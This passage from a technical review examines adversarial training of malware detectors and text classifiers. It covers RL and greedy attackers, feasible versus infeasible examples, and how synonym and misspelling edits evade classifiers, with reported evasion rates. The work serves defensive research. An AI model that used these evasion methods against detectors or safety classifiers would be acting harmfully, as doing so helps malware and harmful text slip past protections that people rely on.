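Apart from sampling error, the measured robustness $1-R(\pi)$ is therefore at least $p$. If the best attacker could evade the detector with 10% of programs but the trained agent managed only 1.6%, the measured robustness would be 98.4% when the true value was 90%. The researchers argue that if an agent finds no route past the detector, either no route exists or none is reachable with the permitted changes. This holds for an optimal agent, but an ordinary one may have missed a route that the permitted changes could reach.

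The researchers expect a final agent with enough training to converge to the optimal policy. But gradient-based RL algorithms improve a policy step by step, and can stop at one that is better than similar policies without being the best overall. The results table contains a small sign of this. Against the untrained model for malware families, the agent succeeded every time with 1,000 changes but 99.8% of the time with 2,000. A larger budget can't hurt an optimal attacker, which can leave the extra changes unused. Convergence is also a common weak point in this literature. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers on RL in security and found that 71.2% gave partial or no evidence that their agents had settled on a stable policy.

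Two further limits would remain even with a perfect attacker. The first is sample size. If all 300 attempts fail, for example, a true success rate of about 1% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The second is that $p$ is an average over programs. A value of 98.4% may mean that most programs never evade detection and a few always do, and a criminal with many programs can use those few.

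A monotonic detector guarantees, without relying on a search for attacks, that adding features to an app never lowers its score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built one for Android in *More Is Never Less*. For each of its internal measures, it keeps only the highest value any feature produces, and its last stage never lowers the score when one of those values rises. None of the five families of attack tested evaded it, and it matched leading detectors on unmodified apps. The guarantee covers only additions, whereas AutoRobust's agent could also replace entries.

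### Working on reports instead of programs

AutoRobust changed the text of the reports and did not produce altered programs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain this choice with a cost estimate. If the agent altered a real program at every step, the sandbox would have to run it for 150 seconds to obtain the new report. With $m$ changes per round and $i$ rounds, the time in hours is

$$T = m \cdot i \cdot \frac{150}{3600}$$

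Each of their rounds had between 50,000 and 200,000 changes, so 15 rounds of sandbox runs would take between 31,250 and 125,000 hours. They put the average at about seven years on their equipment. Editing the reports instead took about 45 hours, roughly 1,360 times faster. The estimate assumes the runs happen one after another. A company with many sandboxes could shorten the seven years considerably, but editing the reports would still be much faster.

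Only the developer can take this shortcut, because an attacker must eventually have a working program. The developer needs only the reports that such programs would produce, but must know how each change to a program would appear in its report. A mistake would fill the training data with reports that no program could produce.

The researchers checked this link on a small scale. They modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the permitted changes while malware was running, and inspected a handful of runs by hand. The malware kept working. This supports the individual rules, but the check didn't cover long sequences with hundreds of changes, and nobody built the thousands of programs that the altered reports describe. The two broken files out of ten in the 2018 study are a reason for caution about changes that should be safe by design.

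Generating altered programs on a large scale remains difficult. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the unreliability of existing generators as a recurring problem. The researchers did obtain altered Windows programs, however, and training on correctly labelled ones reduced evasion on both of their datasets. The benefit of such training therefore extends beyond edited reports.

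### Changes that were missing from the training list

AutoRobust's final attacker was new, but it could make only the same kinds of changes as the attackers used in training. The near-zero success rates were therefore measured with a developer who had anticipated every kind of change. A real attacker may find another kind, or may rewrite the source code and remove an entry after all.

*REPLICANT* tests this situation directly. The permitted changes were pieces of code from harmless apps, as in the Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half of these pieces. An RL attacker limited to the same half succeeded in 8.7% of attempts. They then gave the attacker the other half in steps, and its success rate rose to 91.3% once it had every piece. The added pieces were the same general type of change as those used in training, so a completely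 new technique might be at least as damaging.

Some of the successful attacks in this experiment might not work on a phone. Like AutoRobust, the experiment applied each change's known effect directly to the features, without building the modified apps. It also relied on transplanted code, a method that Scano and colleagues criticise for often leaving apps broken. Even so, the result makes it hard to interpret AutoRobust's numbers as evidence of general resistance to feasible attacks.

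Hardened detectors can also lose their robustness when developers retrain them on new samples, which they do regularly because apps change over time. When McFadden and colleagues retrained hardened detectors every month, the success rate of their fixed attackers rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. It stayed at 0.6% when each monthly update also included a round of attacks on the new malware.

### Feasibility or reinforcement learning?

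AutoRobust allowed only feasible changes, and it also used a different search method from the gradient-based training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to feasibility, citing the comparison across three domains by Dyrmishi and colleagues in support. Their own experiment can't separate the two factors because it lacked a third model, trained on feasible changes selected by a gradient or some other simple search.

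In *SoK*, McFadden and colleagues rebuilt AutoRobust's attack on public data and replaced the trained agent with one that chose its changes at random. They found that this random attacker was already strong. Trained agents could do better, but the list of permitted changes accounted for much of their success. Anderson and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2018, when their agent barely outperformed random changes. However, these results concern how easily an attacker evades a detector. An attacker that is only slightly more successful at evasion may still provide much better training examples.

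*REPLICANT* comes closer to the missing comparison. McFadden and colleagues trained the same seven Android detectors with two attackers that had identical permitted changes. One used RL. The other was the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. After 15 rounds, both attackers tried to evade the hardened detectors, with these average success rates:

| Detectors trained on | RL attacker succeeds | Greedy attacker succeeds |
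|---|---|---|
| RL attacks | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attacks | 62.4% | 35.6% |

All the training examples were feasible by the same standard, yet the detectors trained on greedy attacks remained far more vulnerable than those trained on RL attacks, so feasibility alone was not enough. But against the greedy attacker, two of the seven detectors did slightly worse after RL training than after greedy training, and one of these two still missed 51.2% of the attacks.

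McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the examples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices in the same situation and keeps returning to a small set of changes. The RL agent tries many combinations while learning, and the training data include every successful one. If this explanation is right, another search method with enough variety, perhaps even random choices, might work as well. The researchers used random choices only to measure attacks, so this is untested.

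*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) made another comparison, using Windows malware. It trained some detectors against a gradient attack on the model's inputs and others against an attack that modifies programs. Each kind of training worked against its own attack. Gradient training did not consistently improve resistance to modified programs, which agrees with AutoRobust's result. Training on modified programs gave no protection against the gradient attack, but that matters little in practice if nobody can turn the gradient attack's output into working malware.

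## Can infeasible training examples protect against feasible attacks?

Developers have reason to hope that training on infeasible examples protects against feasible attacks, because infeasible examples are much faster to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed both kinds in three domains. For Windows malware, a gradient attack took 0.002 seconds to produce an altered feature vector, while a feasible attack took 45.3 seconds per file, over 20,000 times as long. The feasible attack was about eight times slower for network traffic and four to five times slower for text.

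In each domain, one model was trained on infeasible examples and another on the same number of feasible ones, and both were then tested with a feasible attack. Training on infeasible examples gave the malware model almost no protection, the network traffic model complete protection and the text model partial protection.

### Windows malware

The malware detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on each file. It used 24,222 features, such as header fields and imported functions. The feasible attack, AIMED, makes ten changes to a malware file, checks in a sandbox that the result still works, and uses a genetic algorithm to develop better variants.

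The infeasible examples came from projected gradient descent (PGD) and two versions of MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that alters feature vectors. One version had to obey constraints the researchers had written down. For example, the number of individual imports switched on could not exceed the total number of imports. The other ignored them. The researchers retrained the forest once on each attack's output, using 1,500 malware files each time.

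| Training examples | Examples that satisfy the written constraints | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked files | – | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 100% | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The test used about 1,000 malicious files, so the gain from PGD amounts to roughly six of them. The constrained version of MoEvA2 is more informative because its examples satisfied every written constraint and still didn't help. Those constraints covered only what the researchers could express in terms of features, and nobody knew how to build a program from the resulting vectors. In this experiment, partly feasible examples were therefore no better than infeasible ones.

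A random forest has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so the researchers computed gradients for PGD from a neural network trained on the same data. PGD may therefore have found weaknesses in the network that the forest did not share. But training on examples from MoEvA2, which needs no gradients, also failed, so the use of a substitute network is unlikely to fully explain the PGD result.

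The 95.24% figure also comes from a model trained and tested on the same attack. The Android detectors in *REPLICANT* lost most of their robustness when the attacker gained new pieces of code, and the experiment that produced the 95.24% figure had no comparable test.

### Botnet traffic

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. The detectors in this domain were neural networks that looked for botnets in network traffic statistics. Many of the constraints are arithmetical. For instance, a packet has a minimum size, and sending more packets changes the total number of bytes.

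The feasible attack, FENCE, uses the gradient to choose one feature, changes it, and then adjusts all related features to keep the numbers consistent. The infeasible attack was again PGD, and none of its examples satisfied the constraints. Both attacks use gradients, and here the researchers generated new examples with both throughout training. The botnet experiment therefore isolates the effect of feasibility fairly well, whereas AutoRobust's comparison could not separate it from the effect of using reinforcement learning.

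| Botnet | Robust accuracy: no adversarial training | PGD training | FENCE training | Clean AUC: no adversarial training | PGD training | FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 |

AUC is the chance, in percent, that the detector scores a random botnet example higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50. Training on infeasible examples protected the detector as well as training on feasible ones, and it reduced ordinary detection less. On Virut, it lowered AUC by about 1 point, compared with 8 for feasible training.

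The Rbot detector was not much better than guessing even before any attack, so its perfect robust accuracy means little. FENCE also altered features rather than actual traffic, although its design should make it possible to produce matching traffic. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) altered denial-of-service traffic both in feature space and before feature extraction. Their results led them to question using feature-space perturbations for network intrusion and to call for more basic research on attacks that alter the traffic itself.

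### Reviews, tweets and news

For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, tweets as offensive or harmless, and news stories by topic. The infeasible attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters in the words that most influence the model. The feasible attack, TextFooler, replaces influential words with synonyms. Adversarial training consisted of one pass over the original texts followed by four passes over attacked texts. They used a second synonym attack, PWWS, only for testing.

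| Texts | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against TextFooler | Robust accuracy against PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Original texts only | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film reviews | Misspellings | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Film reviews | Synonyms | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | Original texts only | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| Tweets | Misspellings | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
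| Tweets | Synonyms | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| News | Original texts only | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| News | Misspellings | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| News | Synonyms | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Against PWWS, an attack neither model had trained on, training on misspellings achieved 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Neither kind of training made the models very robust, and even the best model mislabelled more than half of the attacked texts. Synonym training lowered clean accuracy by 3 points on film reviews, and misspelling training lowered it by 4 points on tweets, though the researchers call the effect negligible.

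This experiment is the closest of the three to a text safety classifier, but it doesn't include gradient attacks on tokens or embeddings, or reinforcement-learning attackers, which are the two kinds in the question about such classifiers. DeepWordBug substitutes characters, and TextFooler uses greedy search. PWWS is a held-out attack, but it makes the same general kind of edit as TextFooler.

It is also debatable whether misspelled messages are infeasible, since anyone can type one and most readers will understand it. Dyrmishi and colleagues class them as unrealistic because a spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. Pierazzi and colleagues would call this a failure of robustness to preprocessing, which differs from a feature vector that matches no object. It is doubtful whether TextFooler's synonym edits always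 keep the meaning. In the paper's example, a "poorly executed comedy" becomes a "faintly executed comedy".

### Direction, distance and shared features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by comparing how the attacks change an input. They propose that training on infeasible examples helps if the infeasible attacks move inputs in the same direction as feasible ones, about equally far, and by changing the same features.

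They measure direction with cosine similarity. If one attack changes an input by $\delta_1$ and another changes it by $\delta_2$, then

$$\cos(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\lVert\delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\delta_2\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if both changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For distance, they introduce a measure called aggressiveness:

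$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the Euclidean distance, $\hat{x}$ is the attacked version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unmodified example whose true label is the one the attacker wants and which the model classifies correctly. An aggressiveness of 1 means the attack moved the input as far as that example.

The four-word spam filter illustrates both measures. The gradient step changed the word counts by $(-1.5,-0.5,-0.5,0.5)$ and the rewrite changed them by $(-1,0,1,0)$. Their cosine similarity is only 0.41, largely because they changed "cost" in opposite directions. Suppose the nearest wanted message contains "cost" and "meeting" once each and neither of the other two words. Its distance from the original message is 2, so the gradient step has an aggressiveness of 0.87 and the rewrite 0.71.

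The measured averages were as follows:

| Data | Infeasible attack | Cosine similarity to the feasible attack | Aggressiveness, infeasible | Aggressiveness, feasible | Protection from infeasible training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | almost none |
| Neris botnet | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | complete |
| Rbot botnet | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | complete |
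| Virut botnet | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | complete |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |

The features that the attacks changed fit the same pattern. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD made small changes to almost every feature, while AIMED changed 266 features in every file and others in only some files. AIMED's changes mostly affected imported functions.

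The explanation fits the contrast between malware and botnets well, but not the one between botnets and text. The cosine similarities for text are about as high as those for botnets, and the distances match better, yet the protection was worse. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the distances for botnets as similar, although the feasible attack moved inputs about four times as far as PGD on Neris and Virut.

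For text, the paper also considers how widely the attacked examples spread out inside the model. Synonym edits of positive film reviews had a spread score 72% higher than misspellings of the same reviews, so training on the misspellings may have missed some of the model's weak spots. But for harmless tweets the difference was only 6%, and the paper reports no such scores for malware or botnets.

The measurements are also hard to compare across domains. For malware and botnets, the researchers used the input features, but for text they used the model's last hidden layer. A two-label classifier tends to separate the classes in that layer, so any successful attack will probably move a text in roughly the same direction there. High cosine similarity in that layer may therefore be weak evidence that two edits resemble each other.

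The paper's table of malware distances also appears to contain an error. It gives a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, whose average distance is 0.02, and of 0 for AIMED, whose average is 42.26. Distances can't be negative, so 1,500 values that average 0.02 can't vary that much. The two standard deviations are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average. Either way, the infeasible examples stayed very close to the original malware, and this may explain their failure to protect the detector as much as their infeasibility does.

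Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether using more infeasible examples could make up for their lower quality. They increased the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 and the number of training passes on misspellings from 5 to 20. Neither change improved robust accuracy against the feasible attacks. They conclude that infeasible examples that don't help on a small scale never will, but a fourfold increase is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

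### Why robustness to one perturbation set need not carry to another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove, for a simple classification task, that resistance to one kind of input change can require vulnerability to another.

Each input has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and consists of one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 times the label. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but for an input labelled $+1$, the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is correct 99.9% of the time.

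One attacker can change every number by up to 0.06. This barely affects the strong clue, but it can move the sum of the weak clues by 600, from an average of $+300$ to $-300$. Another attacker can change any of the numbers by a total of up to 2. This barely affects the sum, but it can turn the strong clue from $+1$ to $-1$. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore withstands only the first attacker, and one that relies on the weak clues withstands only the second.

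No classifier can do well against both attackers. Suppose the first attacker alters an input labelled $+1$. Its strong clue still usually indicates $+1$, but its weak clues now look like those of a $-1$. If the second attacker reverses the strong clue of an input labelled $-1$, the result has the same statistical pattern but the opposite label. Any answer the classifier gives for this pattern is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. Its error rates against the two attackers average at least 50%, which is no better than giving every input the same label. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

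The theorem assumes that attackers alter inputs of both classes. People who attack a malware detector usually alter only malware, which makes defense easier. If $+1$ means malware, a detector could raise an alarm whenever the strong clue or the sum of the weak clues is positive. It would catch about 95% of malware altered by the first attacker and nearly all altered by the second, with false alarms on about 5% of unaltered harmless programs. An attacker who could make both changes to the same program would still evade it almost every time. So the theorem shows that robustness to one attack need not carry over to another, but it doesn't prove that a filter can resist only one of the two.

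Tramèr and Boneh found milder conflicts in image classifiers. Models trained on the worst of several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on each attack alone.

A model for handwritten digits had a much larger failure. It was trained on three types of gradient attack, but classified only 52% of images correctly when attacked without gradients. It had learned to resist one type but only seemed to resist the other two, because its gradients no longer pointed towards damaging changes, a problem known as gradient masking. A model that seems to resist a gradient attack can therefore still be vulnerable to changes within the same perturbation set, and a search using only the model's outputs may find them.

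### When the infeasible set contains the feasible one

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only where a feature-space attack does. This result also supports training on infeasible examples, provided the perturbation set contains every feasible change. Li, Xu and colleagues, who developed the Android defence PAD-SMA, similarly argue that robustness gained in feature space should carry over to real programs despite side-effect features.

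The argument also depends on training making the detector robust across the whole set. PAD-SMA appeared to come close, because none of 15 gradient attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, then built a gradient attack for features that can only be 0 or 1. Against PAD-SMA, it succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50 and 94.56% with no limit. Two other adversarially trained detectors failed against 99.45% and 96.62% of attacks with no limit on changes.

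Earlier attacks were weak partly because they calculated fractional changes and then rounded each feature to 0 or 1, which often undid the evasion. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi kept an older attack but improved the rounding, its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. Text attacks have a similar problem when they turn shifted embeddings back into tokens.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature vectors and did not build any apps, so their results don't measure how often real malware would evade these detectors. But the results show that the detectors lacked the broad robustness in feature space that the argument requires.

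### Files that no longer run

Evidence from detectors that read a program's raw bytes is more favourable to training on infeasible examples. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied three feasible attacks on such a detector. In-place replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement moves code elsewhere and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. The third attack appends bytes to the end of the file. All three use the detector's gradients to choose among changes that should keep the program working.

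Lucas and colleagues also trained a detector on the output of a method called Greedy, which overwrites up to 1% of a file's bytes with the values most likely to fool the detector. The altered files don't run. The researchers hoped the detector would learn to rely less on small groups of bytes with outsized influence, which doesn't require training files that run.

Greedy training gave some protection against all three attacks, reducing the success of displacement by 26%, of in-place replacement by 16% and of appended bytes by 36%. It protected better against appended bytes than training on displacement, a feasible attack of a different kind. Training on displacement lowered the success rate of appended bytes from 84% to 65% on average. But greedy training also weakened ordinary detection. At a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 harmless files, the share of malware caught fell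 from 96% to 86%. Overwriting 3% or 5% of the bytes reduced clean accuracy much further and made the three attacks more successful.

Training on feasible attacks worked better. In the best cases, it cut the success rate from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place replacement and from 84% to 30% for appended bytes. A single detector trained on all three reduced the rates to 14%, 13% and 21%, and caught 91% of unmodified malware. Lucas, Lin and colleagues later described Greedy training as promising but far less effective than training on real adversarial examples (*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, 2024).

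The three feasible attacks are gradient attacks, so these results also show that feasible training can work well without reinforcement learning. They also provide some evidence about random changes, which *REPLICANT* had not used for training. When Lucas and colleagues trained on the same feasible changes applied at random, the success of displacement fell only from 90% to 78%, whereas training on guided changes reduced it to 13%. Training on random in-place replacement gave no protection. However, they trained on every randomly altered file, and keeping only those that fooled the detector might have worked better.

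### Android detectors: a disagreement

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison of adversarial training in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. They agreed with earlier work that feasible examples help preserve clean accuracy, but found that the robustness gains depend on the detector, its features and the attack. Four of them also worked on the extended version of the 2020 Android study (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025).

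Their most striking result concerns a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. They trained one version on the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which is feasible, and another on JSMA, a gradient attack in feature space. They tested both versions against the greedy attack and against EvadeDroid, a feasible attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. The table lists how much robust accuracy each version gained from training.

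| Trained on | Tested against the greedy attack | Tested against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack (feasible) | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA (infeasible) | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Infeasible training protected almost as well as feasible training against the attack used in the feasible training, and far better against the other attack. This may be because greedy attacks lack variety, as McFadden and colleagues noticed. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, a 2022 study of problem-space evasion, also found that training on one feasible attack did not reliably protect against another, although it found feature-space training weak as well.

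The advantage of infeasible training was not general. With RAMDA, a more compact set of features, training on EvadeDroid protected neural networks and decision trees well against both feasible attacks. Using a stronger infeasible attack for training did not reliably help either. Detectors trained on JSMA were more robust than those trained on PGD in exactly half of one set of 240 comparisons, even though PGD finds changes that make the detector more confident in its wrong answer.

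Bostani and colleagues also dispute the claim that additional infeasible examples are useless. They varied the share of malware attacked in each training pass from 10% to 100%, and the neural networks often became more robust as the share rose. For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues had used a random forest and retrained it once, so both results may be right for the models tested.

The effect on clean accuracy varied in the same way. For a linear detector with DREBIN's features, PGD training lowered the F1 score from 86.1 to 72.6 in one setting, while training on the greedy attack lowered it only to 85.1. Bostani and colleagues suggest that infeasible examples push the boundary between malware and harmless apps into regions where no real malware can exist, which leads to mistakes on ordinary apps. The neural network in the same experiment was flexible enough to avoid this, and its F1 score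 rose from 88.9 to 89.7 after PGD training.

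## When is an edited text still fluent and still the same in meaning?

In the malware experiments, a modification was feasible only if the program still worked, which researchers could check by running it. A sentence can't be run, so a developer who wants to train a text classifier on feasible edits needs another way to decide which edits keep the meaning and read naturally. If the check accepts an edit that makes a harmful message harmless, and the developer keeps the old label, the classifier learns to block harmless text. A check that rejects too many good edits keeps the classifier from training on attacks it should withstand.

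### The four constraints for text

Each constraint that Pierazzi and colleagues defined for programs has a counterpart for text:

| Constraint | Programs | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Whatever the attacker's tools can change | Anything a person can type, or whatever edits an automated attack can make |
| Preserved semantics | Run both versions and compare their behaviour | Ask people or a model whether the meaning is the same |
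| Plausibility | Matters if an analyst inspects the code | Matters if a person reads the message |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Survives the removal of dead code | Survives spelling and grammar correction |

The requirement to preserve semantics changes the most between malware and text. The 2020 Android attack put its added code behind conditions that are always false but that analysis software can't easily recognize as false, so the code changed the detector's features without ever running. An attacker can't hide added words this way in ordinary prose, because people read them. For example, adding "if the roads are clear" to "The parcel arrives on Monday" weakens the promise.

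A series of small edits can change a text's meaning even when each version means nearly the same as the one before. By contrast, if every version of a program passes the same tests as the one before, the last version behaves like the first in those tests. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, linked each word to at most eight close neighbours and then followed the links. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attack that makes many small edits should therefore compare each version with the original text, not the previous version.

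*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four constraints specifically for text and illustrates each with a changed version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" violates the semantics constraint, and replacing "compare" with "compares" violates grammaticality. "Am I gonna compare thee" violates non-suspicion because a reader may notice that the wording is too modern. The fourth constraint, overlap, limits how many characters or words may differ, so it resembles a cap on changed features. An edit can satisfy it and still change the meaning, as "winter's" does. Dyrmishi and colleagues also used these four constraints to describe realistic attacks.

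An attack doesn't always have to satisfy all four constraints. Morris and colleagues point out that people who download an illegally copied document may know that somebody altered it and not mind. Whether people who attack safety classifiers need to write plausibly at all is a separate question. An edit can also preserve the meaning of a text but change its correct label, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" in a text that a classifier has to identify as modern or early modern English.

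### Side effects in rewritten sentences

Pierazzi and colleagues compare attacks across domains in a table that lists the feature mapping for text as differentiable but not invertible, and the side effects as zero. The text attack in that table changes characters and single words. The description is roughly right for such edits, since replacing one word with another changes only one embedding.

Grammar can still require further changes. In "A parcel arrives on Monday", replacing "parcel" with "envelope" requires changing "a" to "an". Replacing it with "letters" requires removing the article and changing "arrives" to "arrive". These extra changes are side-effect features. An attack can skip them, but this leaves the text ungrammatical. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 reviews altered by two synonym attacks. It found 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky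 flick", compared with 20 in the original reviews.

Whole-sentence rewrites fit the table even less well. "You will get the parcel on Monday" has more words than "The parcel arrives on Monday", in a different order. The formula $x+\delta$ describes this change poorly because it requires both versions to have the same number of entries in matching positions. The classifier is still differentiable with respect to each embedding, but derivatives describe small changes, and a rewrite is a large one. An attacker who follows the gradient must also get back to real words that form a sentence. Rewriting a sentence is therefore more like modifying malware, where the attacker can use gradients to choose between candidates but must still check that each one is valid.

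### Automatic measures of meaning and fluency

The usual automatic test of meaning is a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. An edit passes if the cosine similarity between the two lists exceeds a threshold. A crude encoder that only counts words shows what can go wrong:

| Compared with "The museum is not open on Sunday" | Similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
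| The museum is open on Sunday | 0.93 | no |
| The museum is closed on Sunday | 0.77 | yes |

Dropping "not" from a seven-word sentence can reverse its meaning while leaving the other six words in place. Any word-overlap threshold that accepts a correct paraphrase with fewer words in common would also accept the reversal.

Real encoders learn their numbers from large amounts of text and do much better. On a standard benchmark, scores from the two encoders that Morris and colleagues discuss correlated with human ratings at 0.782 and 0.865. They still make similar mistakes. TextFooler, the synonym attack from the earlier experiment on reviews and tweets, uses the first of these encoders. In one film review, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and its similarity checks accepted the edit. The classifier's label switched from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack.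 But the edit had made the review more favourable, so the new label may have been right.

Perplexity measures fluency. A language model estimates the probability $p$ of each word given the words before it, and perplexity combines these estimates for a text of $N$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/N}$$

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. If each of four words has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If one word's probability is only 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 32. In a text of 100 words, however, the same odd word raises it only to about 10.5, so a limit on the whole text's perplexity can miss one bad word. Jia and colleagues avoid this dilution by checking how much each substitution lowers the probability of the text. Neither method measures meaning. "The museum is open on Sunday" may well be more predictable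 than "The museum is not open on Sunday". Unusual names and dialect can also make sensible writing score badly.

Grammar checkers apply explicit rules. LanguageTool, a free checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the texts changed by TextFooler. For GeneticAttack, the other synonym attack in the study, the figure was 32%. But a sentence can follow grammatical rules and still sound wrong. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and Morris and colleagues give this as an example of suspicious wording rather than bad grammar.

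### Human judgements of edited texts

Morris and colleagues compared these measures with human opinion. For each combination of attack method and dataset, they randomly selected 100 successful attacks and paid ten online workers to rate each one. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set as the minimum for an acceptable edit.

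Ratings depend on how the question is worded. When people are asked only how similar two texts are, they tend to give high ratings to sentences that share many words, even if the meanings differ. People also disagree with each other. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers. A human rating is therefore an average of differing opinions, and a single rater would be an unreliable test of whether an edit is feasible.

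The researchers then tightened TextFooler's checks until people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. Replacement words needed a similarity of at least 0.9 and whole sentences at least 0.98, and the grammar checker rejected any new error. The strict version found far fewer successful attacks on BERT:

| Texts | Meaning score, original checks | Meaning score, strict checks | Attack success, original checks | Attack success, strict checks |
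|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Some real weaknesses remained. In one review, changing "film" to "films" changed the predicted label from negative to positive. Almost all of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the similarity thresholds. Removing the threshold for single words raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%.

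Strict thresholds also exclude good edits, such as a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Results obtained with them therefore don't show that BERT is fairly robust to all edits that keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to synonym substitution and leave paraphrases open.

In a larger study covering more attacks, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults about more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and guessed whether a computer had altered it. For some altered reviews, they also saw the original and rated how well its meaning had been preserved, from 1 to 4.

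| Reviews | Participants gave the expected label | Participants suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Altered, all nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the expected label of 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement. TextFooler's edits usually kept the label even though their meaning score was mediocre. When training a classifier, the label matters more than the meaning score, because an edit that keeps the label doesn't produce a wrongly labelled example.

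BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text. The reviews they edited aroused less suspicion than average, but people labelled them only slightly more accurately than by guessing. "The food was terrible" is as fluent as "The food was great", and a model that selects words only for fit may choose either. A high fluency score is therefore not evidence that an edit preserved the meaning.

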